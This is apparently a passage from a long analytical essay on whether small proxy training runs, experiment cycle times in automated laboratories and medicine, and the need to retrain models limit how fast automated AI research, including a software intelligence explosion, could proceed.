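L is the model's loss and C is its training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers choose the three values that best fit the small runs, then put in the large run's compute to predict its loss.

Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, reach losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.28. The second tenfold increase helped 20 percent less than the first. Under the power law, this pattern continues:

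| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 3.02 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.82 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 (predicted) | 2.66 | 0.16 |

Here E is 2, A is 2 and α is about 0.097. If the largest run takes 90 days, the third small run would take about two hours on the same chips, or nine days on a hundredth of them. The small runs don't depend on one another, so the laboratory can run all three at once.

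Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the proxy runs. If the third run had scored 3.29 instead of 3.28, the predicted loss of the largest model would be 2.72 instead of 2.66. On the original curve, that difference corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute.

Even so, developers have made good predictions of large models' performance from much smaller runs. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites another developer that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute.

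### Carrying settings to a larger model

Before a large run, developers have to choose training settings such as the learning rate. Trying ten learning rates at full size would take ten frontier runs. The best value for a small model is easy to find but usually wrong for a large one.

Yang and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 with muTransfer. A wider layer adds up more inputs to produce each output. An update pushes the weights in related directions, so their effects add up, and doubling the width at the same learning rate roughly doubles the change in the output. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, halving the learning rate whenever the width doubles corrects for this. Similar rules cover the other settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can then tune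 a small model and use the same base settings for a model orders of magnitude larger.

The rules need adapting when the optimizer or the network's shape changes. Qiu and colleagues found that, for some newer optimizers, the best learning rate still changed with width until they added further corrections. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that one version of the rules also worked for deeper networks, while another failed.

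Developers also use small models to choose training data. *αTransfer* (2026) mentions DoReMi, a method that uses a 280-million-parameter model to set how much of each kind of text to include in the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How often small runs choose correctly

Predicting how well one training recipe will do is easier than predicting which of two will do better. Laboratories rarely learn whether they chose correctly, because they train only the chosen recipe at full size. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on every option they compared. They used 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. They then checked how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the 1-billion-parameter models a higher average score on ten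 multiple-choice tests.

In one study, experiments with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for training larger models about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The larger models needed about 44 times as much compute. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better than ranking the datasets at a single small size. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the small-model predictions were wrong for about 60 of them, though many of these were probably close. It is unclear how well the result carries over to frontier models, because even the largest runs in the study used about a fifty-thousandth of the compute of Llama 3 405B.

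Much lower learning rates can make small models more reliable proxies for large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) measured how similarly small and large models ranked datasets, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three kinds of small model all scored below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones.

Even tiny models can be useful if researchers tune them thoroughly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. But these models are so sensitive to their settings that researchers can miss the law if they try too few combinations. With 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, the team could not fit a usable curve. With 64 the curve was rough, and with 256 it was accurate.

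A search this wide is practical with small models, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters each. The small runs can also be done in parallel, so the search adds little waiting time.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on an old question about transformers, the network design behind most language models. The question was whether to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range, before or after each block. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Experiments on small models led to the same answer, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. This is a fairly weak test, because Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer. One version of their extrapolation, in which each design had its own estimate of E, also predicted that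 putting the layers after each block would eventually work better.

They therefore advise against relying on long extrapolations. Their curves worked well for models about ten times larger than those used to fit them, but estimates of E varied widely from one sample of runs to the next. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports accurate predictions across a tenfold range of sizes. If data grows in proportion to size, a tenfold larger model takes a hundredfold more compute, which is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4.

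Companies also use proxies for models other than language models. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) describes tests on models that rank items in a feed, where proxies cut the compute for experiments by 79 to 88 percent. For the larger of two models, ranking by the small model alone gave errors well above normal variation when predicting clicks. Fitting a curve reduced those errors by 57 to 67 percent, although curves didn't help in DataDecide.

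### When the ranking reverses

The better choice for a small model is sometimes the worse one for a larger model, even when their sizes are not far apart. For example, when good text is scarce, developers train the model on it several times. In tests on text derived from Wikipedia, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. This is probably because larger models memorise repeated text sooner.

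A reversal like this can mislead a whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small models that developers should spend most of any additional compute on larger models rather than more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By then, according to Lourie and colleagues, developers had trained several large models on too little data. Later work traced the mistake to technical choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

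More experiments of the same size might not have exposed the mistake. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested. The difference grows at larger scales, and by 2023 the better recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

Short runs can mislead as well as small ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training, when developers lower the learning rate. Muon was the best optimizer in their tests with modest amounts of data, but two others overtook it when the models trained for longer, on more data. A researcher who picks winners after short runs, as autoresearch does after five minutes, could easily choose the wrong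 optimizer for a long one.

### When gains fade

A change that helps in small runs can also still help at large scale, but much less. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used.

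The best alternative optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest. Much of their claimed advantage came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one common recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

A speed-up of 1.4 times would shorten a 90-day run to 64 days, while 1.1 times would shorten it to 82. Even the eight days saved in the second case could disappear, because optimizers such as Muon do more calculation in each step. Wen and colleagues put the extra time at under 10 percent with good software, but it can be larger. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which tested models that generate media such as images, Muon learned more per step at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time.

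Wen and colleagues extended their curves and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later results suggest this was too pessimistic. Qiu and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model size with muTransfer-style rules, and Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, its advantage quickly vanished. They note that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in the estimated compute, so slightly unsuitable settings can hide a real gain.

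In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept more of the gain by changing the optimizer. Their version of Muon holds the norm of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters it was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. It also beat AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, for which they chose the settings by hand. Moonshot trained a much larger model, Kimi K2, with a variant of Muon.

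When an idea's gain shrinks as models grow, the cause may be poor settings at the larger sizes. A laboratory that drops every such idea would lose some good ones, but it usually needs more large runs to identify them.

### When gains grow

The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because it looks unimpressive at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements such as newer optimizers and normalization methods from a small transformer, first individually and then together. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

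They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the performance they required, from 7.9 times to 29 times within their experiments. Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a gain of 352 times from the switch to transformers and about 3,360 times from all the improvements together. By this estimate, the switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

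The calculation is itself vulnerable to error because it extrapolates from small runs. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed published models and found that scale-dependent improvements of this kind had contributed very little.

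If Gundlach and colleagues are right, automated researchers who test ideas only on tiny models could overlook an architecture as important as the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until training compute has grown enough to use it. But it also offers another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their compute kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different improvements and found them.

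### Abilities that small models lack

Some changes are impossible to test on small models because the models can't do the task at all. If every version of a small model scores zero on a hard test, the scores can't show which version is better.

Small runs sometimes predict large-scale results better when they are scored on a finer measure than the share of problems solved. In DataDecide, small models solved so few programming problems that their scores were nearly useless for choosing between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct solution. With this measure, the small models predicted the better dataset about 80 percent of the time on two programming tests. On two mathematics tests, however, predictions of the large models' accuracy stayed close to chance.

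Loss is another substitute. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Researchers can therefore compare network designs by loss alone, without waiting for an ability to appear. This comparison is unreliable when the training data differs, since a model can then have a lower loss without being better at the tasks that matter. Predicting task performance directly is also unreliable. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve predictably with scale.

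Small proxy runs are least useful for research on agents. A model with 150 million parameters can't complete an hour-long software repair, so reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reward. Researchers have to test changes to the training on a model that can already complete some of these tasks, and wait for its long rollouts to finish.

### Can labour replace frontier experiments?

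Whether small runs are good enough also affects how much a laboratory could gain from automated researchers without buying more chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms tend to increase compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

If the elasticity is zero, the firm needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a haulage company needs one driver per lorry. Extra researchers then achieve nothing without extra compute. Between zero and 1, extra researchers help, but the amount of compute caps progress. Above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute.

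Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the study mentioned at the beginning, using staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 when they measured research compute directly, and −0.10 when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

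Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and firms used far more of it per person, which suggests they were replacing labour with compute. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not replace those experiments with labour.

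The second version does allow for proxy runs. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier compute is as informative as a full-sized one, the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. The estimated elasticity doesn't change as long as that fraction stays the same, because the tests still have to grow with frontier models. Automated researchers could loosen the limit by learning to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of frontier compute, such as a ten-thousandth.

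Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to estimate many of the wages. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that each firm always had enough compute for the same number of frontier experiments, which could make the second result badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Lourie and colleagues cite work that found experiments used more compute than the final training run.

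The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute a limit in both versions. The second estimate stayed at or below 0.13 in all their checks.

### Skipping the intermediate sizes

A laboratory that goes straight from small models to a frontier run saves time and compute. Suppose a change has passed a test that used a thousandth of the frontier run's compute, and the laboratory is considering a second test that would use a hundredth. If the frontier run takes 90 days on the whole cluster, the second test would take nine days on a tenth of the chips. If adopting a bad change would waste all 90 days, the second test saves time on average only when it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing that mistake.

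Most wrong choices waste much less than a whole training run. An optimizer that turns out to be 1.1 times as fast instead of 1.4 is still an improvement, and the second-best dataset may be nearly as good as the best. Skipping the second test makes sense for changes like these. It is riskier for a new network design that could make training unstable or lead to a worse loss, because the laboratory can't easily replace the design halfway through training.

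The laboratory can limit the damage by comparing the loss during the frontier run with the predicted curve and stopping if the loss is far above it. But stopping early might discard a good method, because the optimizer tests show that a method can look worse for much of a run and still finish better.

A laboratory can also test many changes together in one intermediate run. Testing thirty changes one after another would take 270 days at nine days each, while testing all thirty together takes nine days. The laboratory needs to test the combination anyway, because improvements often overlap. Multiplying the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would give a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a factor of only 7.9. If the combined run does badly, the laboratory needs more runs to find out which change is responsible.

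Without intermediate runs, a laboratory also learns less about how far to trust its small runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that proxy runs alone can't show whether their predictions hold at larger scale. Automated researchers could run thousands of proxies a day, but a laboratory that checked them only against consecutive 90-day frontier runs would get about four checks a year.

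## Cycle times in automated laboratories and in medicine

Biologists have always had to wait for bacteria to grow, and chemists for mixed powders to react, which may take hours in a furnace. Some laboratories now use AI systems to plan such experiments and robots to carry them out. Records from these laboratories show how much waiting remains when planning takes little time.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

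In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make a protein using cell-free protein synthesis, a method that uses an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Researchers mix the extract with DNA that encodes the protein, then add amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The best amount of each ingredient depends on the amounts of the others, and there are far too many possible recipes to test them all.

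Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies plus controls. Software checked that the designs were feasible, and Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how much protein each well produced. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

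| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better extract and DNA, internet access, more data, a paper on the best earlier recipe |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

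The whole project took six months. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so the first three must have averaged about 40 days.

Most plates incubated for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, about 3 percent of the project. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but they mention several causes of delay. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, so staff reformulated some ingredients and tested them by hand. Staff also had to buy the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, and they changed the DNA and improved the extract after the third round. The robots served other projects too, and at busy times some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

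A laboratory with enough robots and all its ingredients ready could probably finish a round in little more than a day. The reaction was far from the main limit on speed, since by Amdahl's law its five days of incubation would still allow a speed-up of at most about 36 times.

GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced a gram of protein for $422, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which came from another group. It also produced 27 percent more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues compared their measurements with the other group's published figures, but used the same prices for the main ingredients. The largest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 gained new tools and read the other group's paper, and staff supplied a better extract and better DNA. The experiment can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

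In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The laboratory in this study mostly made each round of experiments larger rather than faster, testing thousands of recipes at a time but completing only six rounds in half a year.

### Berkeley's A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and heating them. In 2023 it ran for 17 days with little human help and tried to make 57 materials that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. It carried out 353 experiments, about 21 a day.

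*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of most steps. A machine mixes the powders for nine minutes, and a robot arm loads the dried samples into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight. A furnace takes about three hours to reach 1,000 °C, for example, and most of that time is a deliberately slow rise to 300 °C. It then holds the temperature for four hours. After the samples cool, the robots grind them and scan each one with X-rays for eight minutes. One round therefore takes at least seven hours in the furnace, plus cooling and about an hour to scan a full load.

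A-Lab worked on many materials at once, each with its own sequence of rounds. For each material, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. A-Lab heated these sets to the same temperature, so they could share a furnace. If every load had held five samples, each furnace would have run about one load a day.

When these recipes failed, A-Lab tested one of the failed sets again at 300 °C lower to see which compounds formed along the way. It then chose ingredients that should avoid the unhelpful compounds. It tested each new set first at the lower temperature and then went up in steps of 100 °C, so a single set could need four heatings in a row. A-Lab also recorded every reaction between pairs of compounds. If a new set led to the same intermediate compounds as a failed one, A-Lab skipped the remaining tests. For some materials, this cut the number of recipes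 to consider by up to 80 percent.

According to the corrected paper, A-Lab made 36 of the 57 materials. The first recipes produced 30 of them, and the follow-up rounds produced only six. Most of the success therefore came from the first recipes, which A-Lab could test in parallel.

Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 materials that A-Lab clearly failed to make. Szymanski and colleagues say that hotter or longer heating, or regrinding the samples partway through, might have helped. They made two more of the materials by regrinding A-Lab's samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Longer heating might have raised the success rate, but it would also have lengthened each round.

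### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis* claimed that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. A little over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had not made any new materials.

Leeman and colleagues criticize the X-ray analysis. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and A-Lab's software compared each sample's pattern with the one it expected from the target. But different materials can have nearly the same pattern, and a mixture of known compounds can resemble a new one. Many of the targets were also crystals in which two elements occupy separate, regular positions. In real samples, the two elements often share the same positions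 at random, and chemists may already know that disordered version. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also say automated analysis of these patterns is not yet reliable.

In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, found four of the results inconclusive, and removed another compound because the software had seen it in training. They still count the other 36 as successes, including those that were partly disordered. The two sides still disagree about what A-Lab made, partly because they define success differently.

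The experiments took 17 days, but the corrected count appeared more than two years later. Much of that delay came from peer review and publication, which A-Lab could not have sped up. More careful checks before publication would also have taken time, but much less.

Newer systems automate more of the work. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, in which AI agents write laboratory procedures, turn them into code for robots, and revise them after seeing the results. The paper argues that laboratory procedures rarely work the first time, because reactions are inefficient, samples get lost, and equipment fails. Agents can revise a procedure quickly, but they still have to wait while it is carried out again.

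### From minutes to years

The table compares these experiments with AI training runs and with slower processes in biology and medicine. The figures for cell division and mice are textbook approximations.

| Process | Typical length | Ways to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in autoresearch | 5 minutes | Set a shorter limit |
| Division of *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes in ideal conditions | Almost none |
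| A-Lab's heating to 1,000 °C | 7 hours, plus cooling | Heat faster or hold for less time, with more failures |
| Ginkgo's protein reaction | 20 hours | Possibly shaking (some plates took 6 hours) |
| Division of human cells in a dish | About 1 day | Almost none |
| Larger run in the ten-day research cycle | 4 days | More chips, faster chips or less computation |
| Mouse generation | About 10 weeks | Almost none |
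| Frontier run | About 90 days | More chips, faster chips or less computation |
| Phase 1 clinical trials | 2.3 years | Faster recruitment and planning |
| Phase 2 clinical trials | 3.6 years | Earlier measures of success |
| Phase 3 clinical trials | 3.3 years | Earlier measures of success, more effective drugs |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Faster procedures |

The clinical figures come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 measures its benefits and harms in many patients. The three phases and the review together take about ten and a half years.

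A phase of drug development usually includes more than one trial. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports an average of 1.7 trials in phase 1, 2.0 in phase 2 and 2.8 in phase 3 for each pairing of drug and disease. The length of a trial depends partly on how soon the outcome appears. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that studies of cancer and immune-system drugs lasted 3.9 years on average, while studies of drugs for the eyes and other sense organs lasted 1.1 years.

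### Amodei on the speed of biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that even these systems would have to wait for experiments, because cells and animals "run at a fixed speed". Many experiments also have to happen in sequence, so a project such as curing a cancer may take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the systems are.

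Amodei nevertheless expects such AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than long experiments. Scientists had also known about CRISPR, which is part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

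The CRISPR example shows that decades can pass without experiments being the main obstacle. But it probably exaggerates how much time could be saved, because researchers first needed experiments to find out how the bacterial system worked.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. He writes that experiments and equipment design have a certain "latency", and that researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Doing massive amounts of work in parallel could add to the gains but would not remove this delay.

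His forecast also requires much shorter clinical trials. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is impossible if more than a tenth of the work stays at its old pace, and trials take up far more than a tenth of drug development time. Amodei says that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a large study to detect such a small benefit. Halving an effect generally quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A highly effective drug would need a much smaller trial, and Amodei thinks development could then take about a year.

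He points out that regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after nine months. But those vaccines had exceptional funding, and the disease was so common that researchers quickly saw enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. A trial of a drug against a slowly progressing disease such as Alzheimer's would have neither advantage, even if the drug worked well.

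Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of the delays over time. For example, experiments on cells might replace some animal experiments, and better computer models might reduce the number of trials. He also expects AI systems to help build better ones, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better systems can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. The objection is fair for trials and laboratory work, where people have already found some ways to do so, but weaker for the time a mouse takes to grow.

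### Surrogate measures

Medical researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate measure, which changes earlier than the outcome they care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, which can take months, instead of how long patients live. US regulators can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure, and according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs on this path finish clinical development about three years sooner.

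A surrogate can be wrong. For example, a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Amodei sees the same difficulty in research on ageing, where the real outcome would take decades to observe. He thinks the field most needs a reliable biological measure of ageing, with a score that improves only when ageing itself slows.

The quality of these early measures may explain why drug discovery has become so expensive. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) note that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge gains in science and technology. Their mathematical model of how companies select drugs focuses on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's results match what later happens in patients. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation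 between test results and patient outcomes by just 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

Suppose candidates' quality is normally distributed and a company picks the candidate with the highest test score. If score and quality are measured in standard deviations above the mean, the winner's true quality is, on average, the expected top score times the correlation between score and quality.

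| Correlation between test and true quality | Candidates tested | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.3 |

The company finds as good a drug from 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.6 as from 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5. With an excellent test, it finds a better drug from only 100. Robots mostly increase the number of candidates, which moves a laboratory from the first row to the second.

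Predictions can also replace some physical tests. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, compared programmes that could each make 200 molecules. Without a model to score molecules in advance, 7 percent of programmes succeeded. When a model scored 20 molecules for every one tested, 73 percent did. The simulation assumes the scoring model has a certain accuracy, so the gain in practice depends on how well the model predicts real test results.

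Ginkgo's experiment also relied on a surrogate. The robots tested most recipes in plates with tiny wells, but the headline results came from larger tubes, where the reaction probably gets more oxygen. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the plates. The most productive recipe in the plates was the second most expensive in tubes, although its plate results varied widely. If the team had relied on the plates alone, it would probably have chosen the wrong recipe. How well a recipe worked also depended on the protein. When the team used one of the recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in easily visible amounts.

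### How AI research differs

AI researchers also build on earlier results, test many variants in parallel, and use small models as imperfect proxies for large ones. Scannell and Bosley's argument therefore applies to them. A laboratory with a million automated researchers could run far more proxy tests, but it might gain more from a few researchers who found a better proxy.

The main difference is that AI researchers can shorten the experiment itself. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun did this on the same chips by improving their code and algorithms. *E. coli* still needs about 20 minutes to divide, after more than a century of study. Biologists can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a faster one, for example by making proteins in a cell extract instead of growing new bacteria for every test. But they then have to check that the replacement gives the right answer, and some questions,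 such as whether a drug harms a mouse's offspring, require waiting for the animals to grow.

In practice, the difference is smaller than this suggests. Laboratory science could become much faster before it reaches its natural limits, because handling, preparation and queues take up much of the time. Ginkgo's rounds lasted 20 to 40 days for a 20-hour reaction. Frontier training runs have stayed at about 90 days despite faster chips. Over the next few years, automation might shorten a typical round of laboratory work more than a frontier run.

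AI research also depends on slow processes outside the computer when the goal is a model that works well in the physical world. Smith and colleagues say their laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. But if a model updated its weights only after each 20-hour reaction, 1,000 updates would take about two years and three months. Overlapping batches would shorten this, but the model would then train on older data.

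Tests on people have the same limit. A company can find out within an hour whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit, but it needs a school year to find out whether an AI tutor helps pupils over that year, and several months to find out whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier over that time. More chips would not shorten either study. The company could measure something earlier, such as test scores after a week, but to learn how well those scores predict the result at the end of the year, it would have to follow at least one group of pupils for the whole year.

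## Models of self-improvement that must wait for retraining

Automated researchers benefit from a better training method only after a laboratory has trained a new model with it, so each round of self-improvement includes a wait. Several analysts have modelled this loop to see whether the wait would prevent a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. In these models, the wait slows an explosion, sometimes by a lot, but does not prevent it.

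### Five doublings become six

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration. Software doubles when a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the compute. Davidson estimates that the number is about five once AI does all the research, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

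The estimate that the pace of progress doubles after every five software doublings ignores retraining. To include it, Davidson splits the work on each new generation of AI into research, which improves the software, and a training run, which turns the improvements into a new model. The pace doubles only if both take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. The laboratory halves the training time by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after every six software doublings.

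Suppose software at first doubles once a month, and the pace doubles after every five doublings. Without retraining, the first five doublings take five months, the next five take two and a half, and so on, for a total of ten months. If retraining adds a sixth doubling to each stage, the total is twelve months, or 20 percent longer. But if the pace would otherwise double after every single software doubling, adding one doubling to each stage raises the total from two months to four. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in forecasts where progress accelerates fastest.

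At the end of this time, progress in the model becomes infinitely fast. In reality, some other limit would prevent this. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that research pauses during training. When Davidson wrote, training runs took about three months and one to two years passed between frontier models, so training was the shorter part of the cycle.

### If automation arrives suddenly

In Davidson's other model, a spreadsheet, waiting for retraining matters much more. The model assumes that a laboratory has just spent 100 days and 10^29 operations training an AI that can do all AI research. Algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times today's pace. The laboratory uses half its training chips for research and the other half to keep training the AI. For comparison, Davidson also calculates what happens if all the chips go to research and every improvement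 takes effect immediately.

With retraining, progress starts slowly because new training at first adds little to the 100 days already done. After 60 days, each new training operation is as effective as four of the original ones, but the model's total effective training is only 1.6 times the original. It reaches 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. The AI's productivity as a researcher grows in proportion to this total. These figures come from a table in the note. The surrounding text gives larger ones, so Forethought is right to call the work rough.

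The table shows how many months the explosion takes in each version. The rows with fewer doublings also start with faster progress.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the main case, which assumes three doublings, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Assuming three doublings is more aggressive than Davidson's own estimate of five.

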